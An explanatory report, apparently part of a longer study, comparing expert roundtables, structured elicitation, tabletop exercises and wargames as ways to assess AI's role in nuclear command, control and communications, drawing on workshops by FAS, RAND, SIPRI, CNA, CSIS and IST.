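# Methods for assessing AI in nuclear command, control and communications

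## What nuclear command and control is, and why AI in it is studied with discussions and games

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and passes orders to its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the American version comprises more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Much of it dates from the Cold War, and the United States is now modernising it, which raises the question of what artificial intelligence (AI) would change in how people make nuclear decisions. Outsiders cannot test that on the real systems, so researchers convene experts, run tabletop exercises and play wargames, and some now use language models, the AI systems that generate text, as the players.

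### From warning to order

Saltini and colleagues describe an American sequence that begins when infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch. Ground radars then track the object in flight. The warning system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. The alert goes to command centres, where officers compare it with other sources and assess whether the attack is real, where the missiles are heading and how long remains before they land. Officers report a credible threat to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Once the president has decided, software composes an authenticated message, which is sent by several redundant routes to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submarines under water. If an attack has destroyed the ground stations, Navy aircraft relay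 the order.

Official American policy divides this sequence into five functions, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans, bringing the president into conference with advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and directing the forces. All five are subject to two requirements, which specialists together call the "always/never" rule. Positive control means that the weapons always work exactly as ordered, and negative control means that nobody can ever use them without the president's explicit authorisation. These requirements conflict. For example, a back-up route for sending orders after the capital is destroyed supports positive control, but it is also another route that somebody could misuse.

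The always/never rule governs what happens to an order, but not whether the information behind the order is true. A president who orders a launch because of a false warning breaks neither half of the rule, since the launch was explicitly authorised and the weapons worked as intended. This gap matters a good deal for AI because most of the AI now under discussion would work on that information.

Other states organize nuclear command differently. China has a simpler system with less Cold War hardware to retrofit, while India and Pakistan place their weapons under collective bodies led by their prime ministers. Findings about an American president with minutes to decide may therefore not apply to a Pakistani committee.

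### Where AI could enter

Most of the AI tools that researchers worry about fit within three functions, though an expert roundtable in 2026 used eight narrower categories.

Strategic warning is the detection and assessment of a possible attack. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes an example already in service, the Pathfinder system at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches the approaches to North America. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and no operator saw all of it.

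Decision support is software that assembles, ranks or recommends information or options for the human who makes the decision. When sensors report a launch, existing programs calculate each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and check the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to go further and recommend courses of action within moments.

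Targeting means choosing and ranking what to strike. Traditional planning relied on fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics. An AI tool could keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence arrived, reordering the target list almost immediately after a new launch was detected.

These functions use one another's output, so an error in the warning picture can pass into the recommended options and then into the target list. At each step, the error looks a little more like an established fact.

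None of the three involves launch authority, meaning a machine's power to start a nuclear attack without a human decision. The decision-support tools in today's American system process information, suggest options and transmit orders once a human has authorised them. Public discussion usually begins with the idea of a launch algorithm, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that governments have found this fairly easy to disavow. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), the retired American general argued that the most consequential risks may instead come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe to be true. He separates command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible.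 Advanced AI can affect both, in different ways. One familiar danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a commander with full legal authority could base a decision on a summary that left out the one doubtful sensor.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI the systems already contain. Mishra and Reiner describe the tools in NC3 so far as narrow, each built for a bounded task, and note that missile warning relies on rule-based programs whose output human operators validate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) likewise calls the existing warning systems semi-automated. But in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control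 to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Three months later, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear AI was a secondary priority at the Pentagon, with some work continuing on the cybersecurity of NC3. Both can be right, since the command can use AI to sift its data while the department focuses mainly on conventional operations.

### What governments have said about human control

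Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to an August 2026 count in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The count comes from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects the wording of these statements.

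| State | Statement | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing presidential decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same conference | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
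| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control at all times, whatever use of AI the systems contain |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and United Kingdom, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
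| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports human control over use decisions and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it |

India's sentence covers decisions, while the American and French texts also cover the actions that inform a decision, which, read literally, include warning and decision support. But there is no agreement on what a human must do in warning and decision support. The Pentagon's 2012 definition puts a human "in the loop" when a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets, and "on the loop" when the operator can stop the weapon but need not approve each attack. Both definitions describe weapons and do not fit software that gives advice. An analyst who clicks through forty machine-written assessments an hour might meet the literal wording of the American pledge. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control"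 into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

On 20 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This later agreement leaves the count at seven because both countries were already in it. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Perry World House wrote the same month that governments had still made no formal commitment to renounce AI launch decisions. These statements declare policy but leave almost entirely open how AI advice affects a human decision-maker, which the discussions and games try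 to find out.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

Much of NC3 is classified, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to draw inferences from public documents. For example, the US Navy is developing a high-capacity data link for sharing intelligence and command information across its fleet. The contractor's description does not mention AI, but the three researchers infer from the technical specifications and official remarks about modernisation that the next version will probably include it. This inference is reasonable, but any exercise built on it relies partly on a guess.

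History is little help either. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of how leaders behave in one, with or without AI. India and Pakistan fought a conventional conflict for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistani territory. But even a perfectly documented crisis of that kind could not show what an AI adviser changed, because there would be no identical crisis without the adviser to compare it with.

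The speed at which AI changes also complicates these studies. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, says her group's first large series, on cyber vulnerabilities and NC3, ran for three years with 580 players. Its game on AI in a US-China crisis took two or three years to reach about 300 players. In that time, the AI that players know from daily life changes greatly. Studies that question language models directly are faster to run, but their results become outdated sooner. Jensen and colleagues state that their findings hold only for the model versions they tested.

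I would not put equal weight on the three obstacles, and the last is the most open to dispute.

Perry World House argues that militaries can absorb AI only slowly, and that this matters more than how fast AI advances. If so, a study of how officers treat machine advice may stay relevant for years, and for longer than a study of one named model.

### The methods, from loosest to tightest

What separates the methods is how far the organisers constrain the people taking part.

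A roundtable or workshop is a moderated expert discussion with no assigned roles and no consequences for what anyone says. Participants can reject the question, change the subject or raise a danger the organisers had not considered.

In a scenario exercise, experts reason from a description of a future world, such as one in which two rivals have both automated their missile warning. They still speak as themselves, but they take the facts of the scenario as given.

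A tabletop exercise adds roles to a discussion. Participants play officials such as the defence minister or the head of intelligence, and discuss what they would do as a facilitator leads them through a staged crisis.

Schneider and two colleagues define a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences for the players' choices and an immersive scenario. Deciding those consequences is called adjudication. In the Sigma games of 1964, in which senior American officials played through the war in Vietnam, a control team decided how well strategic bombing worked and how public opinion reacted. The results of a player's choices in such a game therefore depend partly on the control team's beliefs about the world.

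In an experimental wargame, researchers run a game many times and randomly assign groups to different versions of the scenario, called conditions. For example, some teams might get a warning report from human analysts while others get the same report from an AI system, with everything else held constant.

Language-model games do not fit into this ordering. In these simulated crises, language models choose the moves, so the organisers can control nearly everything and repeat the game as often as they can pay for. Because the games have no human players, they are not wargames under the four-part definition.

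Published labels do not reliably follow these distinctions. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that her own definition "in no way corresponds" to historical usage, and the archive she is building puts simulations, tabletops and exercises under one heading. The reports on the Sigma games open with a notice that the games are not wargames in the typical sense. It is safer to check what the participants could do, and what followed from it, than to rely on the label.

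Constraining participants more tightly makes it easier to compare how different groups behave, but it also gives them fewer chances to surprise the researchers. A general at a roundtable can object that no president would ever see such a report, whereas a player in an experiment has to act on it.

### Teaching, exploring and testing

Organisers run games for three purposes: teaching, exploring possibilities and testing hypotheses. A teaching game succeeds if players leave with a better understanding of the problem, for example after experiencing how short twenty minutes is. It may produce no findings. Organisers use exploratory games to find ways a crisis could go wrong, questions nobody has asked and options planners missed. One play can be enough, because a single plausible path to disaster is worth knowing about. Researchers use hypothesis-testing games to find out whether a particular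 condition changes behaviour, such as whether teams with an AI adviser escalate sooner than teams without one. They need a comparison, repeated play and a measure of escalation fixed beforehand.

Problems arise when a result produced for one purpose is used for another. If a team in an exploratory game launches after an AI tool misreads a radar track, the game shows that players can reach that outcome by a route they find believable, but not that the tool made it more likely. According to Schneider, most US Defense Department games are played only once or held once a year, which suits them to teaching and exploring. Her own group repeats its games with different samples of players to find patterns that hold beyond one session.

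### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is the extent to which a difference between groups can be attributed to the condition the researcher varied. Suppose that teams with an AI warning tool escalate more, but the organisers gave the tool to serving officers and a plain briefing to students. Nobody can then separate the effect of the tool from the effect of profession. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but with only a few teams, most of the hawkish players can still end up in one group by chance.

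External validity is how far a result would hold for real leaders, systems and crises. Schneider's group ran the same game with NATO players and with military officers in South America, and the South Americans were more likely to attack the opponent's nuclear forces and to do so early. She tentatively attributes this to NATO officers having had fifty years of talk about nuclear stability. If the group had run the game in only one of the two places, it might have mistaken a regional habit for a general one. On questions of broad strategy, however, she finds that expertise matters less than one would expect, and that undergraduates often play much as senior practitioners do. If that holds up, the usual objection to using student players is weaker.

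Construct validity is how well a study's setup represents what it is meant to represent. Jensen and colleagues presented nuclear decisions to language models as single multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that this format represents such decisions only narrowly. A real government could consult its allies, send a private signal or ask for more information, but the models could not choose any of these options.

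Secrecy makes construct validity the hardest of the three to achieve in work on NC3. In many designs, the "AI system" would be a line on a briefing card, such as "The software rates the attack as 90 per cent likely to be real." Designers without clearance cannot compare that card with the display an officer would see, or know whether the real tool would show its sources, its past errors or even a percentage. A player who ignores the card may distrust AI, or may have been given too little information to trust it.

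## Expert workshops and roundtables

A roundtable needs only a room, a guest list and a note-taker, so it is the quickest way to collect expert opinion on AI in NC3. The hosts publish numbered findings some weeks after the meeting. The reliability of those findings depends mostly on how the hosts chose the participants, ran the discussion and wrote up the results.

### From invitation to findings

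On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by builders of the first atomic bombs, convened a roundtable in Washington on AI and nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, partnered on the event and paid for it. The federation's account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), appeared in March. It is a good case to examine in detail because it reprints the papers that participants received beforehand.

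More than 60 people from government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy attended. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Donald Bacon gave a congressional perspective.

Each of the two panels had a short paper to read beforehand as a common starting point. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote about the limits of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He argued that inspectors can count the material that goes into a bomb and know roughly how much is too much, but that an equivalent threshold for computing power is far harder to set. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Pentagon's Joint Staff, divided nuclear command and control into five functions and judged how risky AI would be in each. For decision-making, he started with the Black Book, the binder of reference material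 that supports an American president's nuclear decisions. He imagined putting its contents on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then having the software infer what the president is trying to find, and finally having it recommend courses of action. He considered each step potentially reasonable but thought each probably added risk.

The hosts summarized the remarks of more than 60 people in four pages. They found that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is informative but incomplete, and that the risk varies widely depending on where AI is used in the nuclear enterprise. They also found that testing, norms and mutual understanding between AI developers and nuclear specialists all lag behind the development of new uses.

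Under the second finding, participants sorted the possible uses into eight categories: weapons research, situation monitoring (which includes early warning), decision-making, planning, communications, diagnostics and maintenance, force management (training, logistics and deployments), and force direction. Force direction ranges from more robust links for sending orders to a fully automated launch authority. Participants thought that research might be less risky and that decision support could carry extreme risk.

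The hosts then set out five policy options for the United States:

- explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions
- a testing regime built for nuclear-related AI
- a preference for lower-risk uses, with barriers to stop those tools drifting into riskier ones
- regular channels between government, AI developers and the nuclear community
- gradual norm-building, without waiting for one comprehensive institution

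They present the options for discussion and state that listing them does not imply any participant's endorsement.

### Who is speaking

The document combines the views of several people in a few pages, so quoting all of it as "what experts think" will misrepresent a good part of it.

| Passage | Whose statement it is | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| AI can enter nuclear systems in eight ways | Participants, with later editing by the hosts | The text credits participants, but a footnote to the eighth category cites an event page dated 18 February, eight days after the meeting |
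| Delay in answering a possible escalation can help to calm it | One panellist | The text credits "a panelist" |
| The Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy runs against that advice | The hosts | The text names no speaker and cites the strategy document |
| The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic holds lessons for nuclear AI | The hosts, after the meeting | The text says the meeting did not discuss it, and the news story it cites dates from 27 February |
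| The United States should consider five policy options | The hosts | They credit the panels "and subsequent analysis" |
| AI in planning is probably on the less risky side | Long alone | He signed the pre-read, which participants had before the meeting |

Participants' views and the hosts' own can also be hard to tell apart within a paragraph. In the option on testing, the hosts write that participants repeatedly warned against treating nuclear-related AI like ordinary business software. The hosts then advise Congress and the executive branch not to rely on general-purpose testing frameworks, without attributing that advice to anyone. The advice may well follow from the warning, but only the warning can be cited as the participants' view.

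Another passage was probably distorted when the discussion was condensed. The hosts explain the extreme rating of decision support by writing that such AI "potentially automates the occurrence of a global catastrophic event", but a tool that ranks options for a president does not automate a launch. Under the third finding, participants themselves complained of analysts who move too quickly from support tools to systems that act on their own. Someone in the room may have made the same mistake, or the drafter may have merged two remarks.

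### The same hosts a year earlier

The Federation of American Scientists had held a first workshop on 27 February 2025, again with money from the Future of Life Institute. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), 30 people met for a full day without classified material. They discussed definitions, where AI would be riskiest, how people respond to machines, and China.

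The organisers wrote all three pre-reads. Jon Wolfsthal, who ran the federation's global risk programme, wrote one alone and another with his colleague Oliver Stephenson. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wrote the third, so the funder's head supplied part of the common starting point. In 2026 the organisers used outside authors, which was a clear improvement. The tone also changed. In 2025 the hosts "recommend" five actions and tell policymakers to act now, but in 2026 they offer a range of options.

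Some of the 2025 findings closely follow the pre-reads. Wolfsthal's paper names four nuclear-armed states that had said humans should stay in control, and attendees "noted" that four of the five major nuclear powers had said so. Aguirre's paper describes a long record of automation bias, and the findings mention a considerable literature on it. Experts would probably have known both facts already, but a reader cannot count a paper and the matching finding as two independent sources.

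The two documents also seem to disagree about planning. In 2025 participants put it among the higher-risk uses, alongside targeting and decision support, while Long's 2026 paper rates it as relatively safe. One judgement comes from a group and the other from a single author, so the difference doesn't show that experts changed their minds. The judgements also concern different tasks. The 2025 group was thinking of war plans that depend on assessments of an adversary, for which reliable data are scarce. Long's examples are sorting satellite images, where analysts already use machine learning, and plotting routes for bombers.

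### Earlier workshops

Researchers had been running such workshops for nearly a decade. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, held three in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, and funded them from donations and its own income. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes four imagined futures that the organisers used to start discussion at the first workshop, including one in which Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. The organisers brought AI researchers together with nuclear specialists at the second, and presented the earlier results to policy practitioners, including officials, at the third.

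Geist and Lohn name no participants and sort the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" doubt that AI will manage the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance. "Alarmists" think it might, or that rivals will believe it can. "Subversionists" focus on an enemy's ability to trick AI. Other parts of the report did not come from the discussions. For example, a separate RAND model produced the estimate that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one mobile missile launcher.

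The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held workshops in different regions because it hypothesized that AI would affect each differently. With funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, it held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019, and a transregional workshop in New York. By SIPRI's account, the Colombo workshop combined presentations with small groups that built scenarios, and the first two had a similar format.

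SIPRI's participants then published signed essays, so readers can see who holds which view. Boulanin (2019) collected 14 experts' perspectives from the first workshop in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, and Saalman (2019) edited a second volume under the same title with 13. In the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) give their own conclusions. They consider it too early to determine AI's net effect on stability and offer only "informed speculation".

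*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department by the American research organisation CNA, used a more structured format. CNA first compiled what the United States, Russia and China were doing with AI in nuclear operations, then imagined their AI-enabled forces in about 2035. It gave this picture to two groups of experts, who met on separate days for workshops of identical design. Participants brainstormed how the three forces might interact in a loosely sketched conflict, then listed risks and opportunities while CNA's note-takers recorded them. The team wanted people who could "credibly generate reasonable hypotheses", which is a modest and accurate description of what a workshop produces.

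Using two separate groups also provides a check, because a danger raised independently by people who never met is less likely to be one talkative participant's preoccupation. McDonnell and colleagues used the groups mainly to widen the range of ideas, and combined the results with published research and their own analysis.

### What discussion is good for

Discussion is most useful when it uncovers a mechanism, a chain of steps by which AI could make a crisis better or worse. One person can suggest it, and others can check the logic on the spot. Participants in 2025, for instance, pointed out that AI's faster analysis of warning data might encourage faster decisions, raise the tempo of the conflict and leave leaders with less time to decide, rather than the extra time many people hope for. That would matter because, as the 2026 panellist's point about delay suggests, slow diplomatic and other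 human channels act as a brake.

RAND's workshops identified a subtler mechanism, which depends on whether states believe they can fool an AI system. If AI learns to find mobile missile launchers, which states keep on the move so that some will survive an attack, their owner may fear losing them and feel pressure to strike first. That fear subsides if the owner is confident of fooling the AI. But a state that believes it can fool its enemy's warning system may be tempted to attack. The same technical weakness can therefore calm one crisis and worsen another, so AI does not have a single effect on stability.

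Discussion also reveals words that people use in different senses. One is "planning", as the contrast between 2025 and 2026 shows. Another is "human control", which the 2025 attendees also noticed was vague in governments' pledges.

Clarifying terms usually narrows the question. Wolfsthal writes that experts argue about AI in NC3 along almost theological lines until somebody names a specific use. A person who distrusts automation in nuclear operations may have no objection to software that predicts when a component will fail. The 2026 participants reached much the same view, that risk should be judged after specifying the system, the function it would affect and the human control that remains. Researchers can vary those details in an experiment, which they could not do with "AI in NC3" as a whole.

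### What it cannot measure

A workshop cannot establish how often anything happens. When participants say that decision support could present extreme risks, they make no comparison and give no probability, and nobody could calculate one from the discussion.

Workshop participants have disagreed about whether national leaders would trust an AI adviser. In 2017, some of RAND's participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it. Geist and Lohn noticed, anecdotally, that the split was generational. Almost eight years later, the Federation of American Scientists' guests had a similar argument. Some thought that national leaders, being older, would be slower to trust AI, and others replied that leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do. A third workshop would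 probably divide the same way, so answering the question requires watching people use such a tool.

Agreement among workshop participants is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they have read the same papers and listened to one another. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, their errors are of similar size, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. By a standard formula, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. Sixty experts are then equivalent to about five independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and about two if it is 0.5. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation at these events. However, a correlation of zero is implausible among people who share reading and a profession.

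SIPRI's signed essays have the same problem. Boulanin writes that contributors to the first volume reached the same broad conclusion regardless of their country. But they had also spent two days together in Stockholm, and most of the essays are expanded from talks they gave there and revised in light of the discussion.

### Why a room may agree

The way participants are selected can bias a workshop. Geist and Lohn admit that the AI engineers at their workshops were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so less worried views may have been under-represented. CNA chose its participants by professional experience and publication record, which is a sensible way to find experts, but people who write about AI and nuclear risk are more likely than most to think the risk deserves attention. Funding has a less direct influence. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on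 catastrophic AI risk, and such a funder will tend to pay for meetings on that subject. There is no sign that it dictated any finding, and the federation states that the views expressed are not necessarily the funder's.

Participants may also have anchored on what they read first. Five of the eight categories that the 2026 participants produced have the same names as the five functions in Long's pre-read. The other three correspond to weapons design, message routing and maintenance, which his paper also discusses. Participants did not necessarily copy him, since the five functions are standard American terminology and one of the 2025 pre-reads also lists them. Still, the eight categories are poor evidence that experts would divide the field this way without the pre-read.

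McDonnell and colleagues acknowledged that they deliberately anchored their groups by circulating a picture of 2035 in advance, which gave participants a common reference point. It used high-end estimates of each country's nuclear forces, so the brainstorming started from the assumption of large arsenals. The team asked about opportunities as well as risks to avoid biasing the answers.

It is hard to tell from outside whether workshop participants agreed with an expert or deferred to one. At RAND's second workshop, subgroups considered whether AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, dominated by nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In this technique, one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from real examples, and the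 group judged that states could use such methods to hide their launchers. The answer therefore depended on who was in the group. The other members of the second group may have followed the expert because the argument was good or because they could not assess it. Participants at the third workshop reached no consensus on these techniques, and Geist and Lohn suggest that most of them did not know the technical details.

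The most serious gap in the workshops' evidence is Russian and Chinese opinion. Geist and Lohn argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on its actual capabilities. People meeting in Washington can only infer those beliefs. When the federation's 2025 guests discussed China with two academic specialists, they mainly asked whether anything China did should change the American analysis.

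Inviting experts from more countries can bring in different views, as SIPRI's work shows. Its Beijing workshop, run with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, included Chinese, Russian, Japanese and South Korean experts. Saalman reports in the resulting volume that East Asian experts stressed the advantages of machines that decide by objective criteria and so avoid human error. This is nearly the opposite of the Washington panellist's argument for slow human channels. In September 2025 SIPRI brought together diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states to discuss military AI and nuclear escalation. However, an expert from a closed political system may say little that departs from official policy, and few people of any nationality know what their own commanders would do.

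### Structured elicitation

The main remedy is structured expert elicitation, in which experts commit to an answer before discussing the question. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed early in the Cold War. Details vary, but a typical exercise runs as follows.

1. The organisers write questions with definite answers. "Is AI in NC3 dangerous?" will not do. "Will the US government publish criteria for assessing AI in NC3 before the end of 2028?" will, and it follows directly from the 2025 attendees' complaint that they knew of no such criteria.
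2. Each expert privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
3. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
4. The experts discuss the differences, in writing or in person, and privately give a second estimate.
5. The organisers publish both rounds, including the spread, and score the forecasts when the outcomes are known.

The private first round keeps experts from deferring to the senator or the famous engineer, because nobody yet knows what either thinks. It also shows how much the experts agreed before they influenced one another. If their estimates converge in the second round, the cause may be good arguments or conformity, so the first estimates have to stay on the record.

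Anchoring needs a further step, because papers read in advance can sway even a private answer. The simplest fix is to collect the first estimates before sending out any papers. With 60 participants, organisers could also randomly assign half to read one paper and half to read another. The difference between the two groups' estimates would show how much the reading affected them.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. An expert who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and over many questions they distinguish knowledgeable experts from those who only sound confident.

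McDonnell and colleagues attached numerical ranges to the probability words in the table of current AI uses that their own team compiled. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 per cent. They put the chance that China was pursuing AI for early warning at roughly even, or 45 to 55 per cent. That estimate is clear enough to score, but the evidence needed to check it is presumably secret.

The absence of nuclear war leaves little evidence for scoring experts' forecasts of it. Suppose one expert puts the chance of nuclear use at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent. Thirty years without nuclear use would have a probability of about 74 per cent if the first expert is right and 97 per cent if the second is. That outcome would therefore favour the second expert by only about 1.3 to 1, although their estimates differ tenfold. Conditional forecasts, such as that an AI adviser would double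 the risk in a given crisis, are even harder to score because there is no matching crisis without an AI adviser for comparison.

Organisers can ask experts to forecast near-term events, such as new official guidance or the public announcement of a new warning system, and give more weight to those who forecast well. This is worth doing because it would at least identify people who follow the subject closely. But skill at predicting a defence ministry's announcements for next year may have little to do with judging how a president would treat a machine's advice during an apparent missile attack.

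## Tabletop and scenario exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the organisers cast an expert as the president's adviser, present a machine's warning and ask for a recommendation before anyone learns what happens next. At a roundtable, the expert can only guess how a president would treat such a warning. Although the players in an exercise know that no missiles are coming, a recommendation is harder to hedge than an opinion, and the other participants can challenge it.

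### The parts of a tabletop exercise

Organisers start by assigning roles. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France at which fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. That crisis was not nuclear, but roles serve the same purpose in any tabletop exercise. A role determines whose interests a player has to protect and what the player can order. It also makes it easier for a cautious official to argue for a strike without personally endorsing it.

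The organisers then release information in stages, often called injects. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two such exercises in early 2023 and described them in *Algorithmic Stability* (2024). Players led "Green State", whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. In the second round they learned that Purple had fired about 40 cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base. Half got through, killing perhaps 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. In the third round Purple hit Green's own early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened nuclear use if Green struck again. Because players do not know what will happen next, organisers can observe when the players change course.

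Players must make a decision at the end of each round. CSIS had its players begin by choosing three options from a menu of 24, with six each in diplomatic, informational, military and economic categories, graded by severity. A menu makes choices easy to count. Free-form recommendations let players propose their own options, but someone then has to judge whether one team's "firm private warning" is milder than another's "show of resolve".

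A facilitator keeps the discussion on the decision and answers questions about the scenario, and those answers can alter the exercise. If a player asks how accurate the warning software is and the facilitator improvises "about 90 per cent", that figure becomes part of the scenario for that group but not for other groups running the same exercise.

After the last round, players drop their roles and explain their decisions in a debrief. Organisers need these explanations because players can make the same choice for different reasons. For example, two advisers may both have ignored a warning tool, one because its report looked wrong and the other because nobody at the table could say how it worked, and the record of their choices would not show the difference. People tend to make their reasons sound neater in hindsight, so it also helps to collect written reasons during play.

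Many tabletops have no real adjudication. CSIS scripted Purple's moves without telling the players, and Purple escalated regardless of what Green did. CSIS calls this a "1.5-sided" design. Everyone faces the same crisis, so their choices are comparable, but players never find out whether restraint would have worked.

### Adding AI one step at a time

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US West Coast think tank that works with technology firms and government, designed a tabletop exercise specifically on AI in NC3. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, part of a project for the US State Department's arms control bureau. The project brought in senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, as well as AI researchers, many of them from the safety field.

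Players acted as national security advisers to an executive during a crisis among four fictional countries. The designers planned the rounds so that AI would reach further into the command system each time:

| Round | What the designers added |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI tools enter the command system |
| 1.5 | An adversary matches those tools and tries to outdo them |
| 2 | Software fuses the separate data feeds into one stream |
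| 3 | The fused stream feeds a decision-support tool |
| 3.5 | An attacker goes after the decision-support tool |
| 4 | Targeting becomes part of the decision-support tool |

The finding that Wehsener and colleagues stress most is that players expressed more confidence in human sources of advice than in machine ones. This contrasts with the over-trust that other researchers have seen in people using automated tools. Some players explained that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not an algorithm. Several others replied that people probably overrate human intelligence too. Nobody measured the size of the gap in confidence, and Wehsener and colleagues suggest it as a subject for further study. Players also worried about automation bias, fearing that decision-makers would believe the machine too readily, though they showed little sign of this bias themselves.

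The exercise also showed that AI researchers and policymakers used the word "explainability" differently. Researchers meant technical methods for showing what drives a model's output, while policymakers often meant that an expert could describe to them how the model had reached its conclusion. A heat map of the pixels that mattered to a missile-detection model might satisfy an engineer but be useless to an adviser with six minutes left. The researchers also doubted that some of the fictional systems could exist, while the policymakers could not tell which ones were realistic and distrusted whatever was hard to understand. The policymakers' distrust is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the systems. One session is enough to discover a misunderstanding like the one over "explainability", so that finding depends less on sample size than the others do.

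Players found CasX, a targeting algorithm for reducing casualties, fairly unproblematic. DialY, a targeting tool that estimated the risk of escalation, was far more controversial, although some players thought it might suit non-nuclear operations or become useful if it suggested ways to lower the risk. Wehsener and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that analysts can check a casualty estimate against population maps and weapon effects, but they have no record of nuclear wars against which to test a prediction of what an enemy leader will do. Users could also take a low score from DialY as permission to strike.

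Players were wary of many of the systems but willing to leave them on during the crisis to measure their accuracy. Some would test a system in a crisis but not use it. That position makes sense only if someone keeps the test output away from the decision-makers, because an adviser who has seen "attack likely" on a screen cannot easily ignore it just because the tool is being tested. Players also suggested treating the systems as demonstrations and telling the adversary that they were still in development. Some wanted to move money from AI research into conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems, although the rounds were not designed around that question.

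### Generating a hypothesis or verifying it

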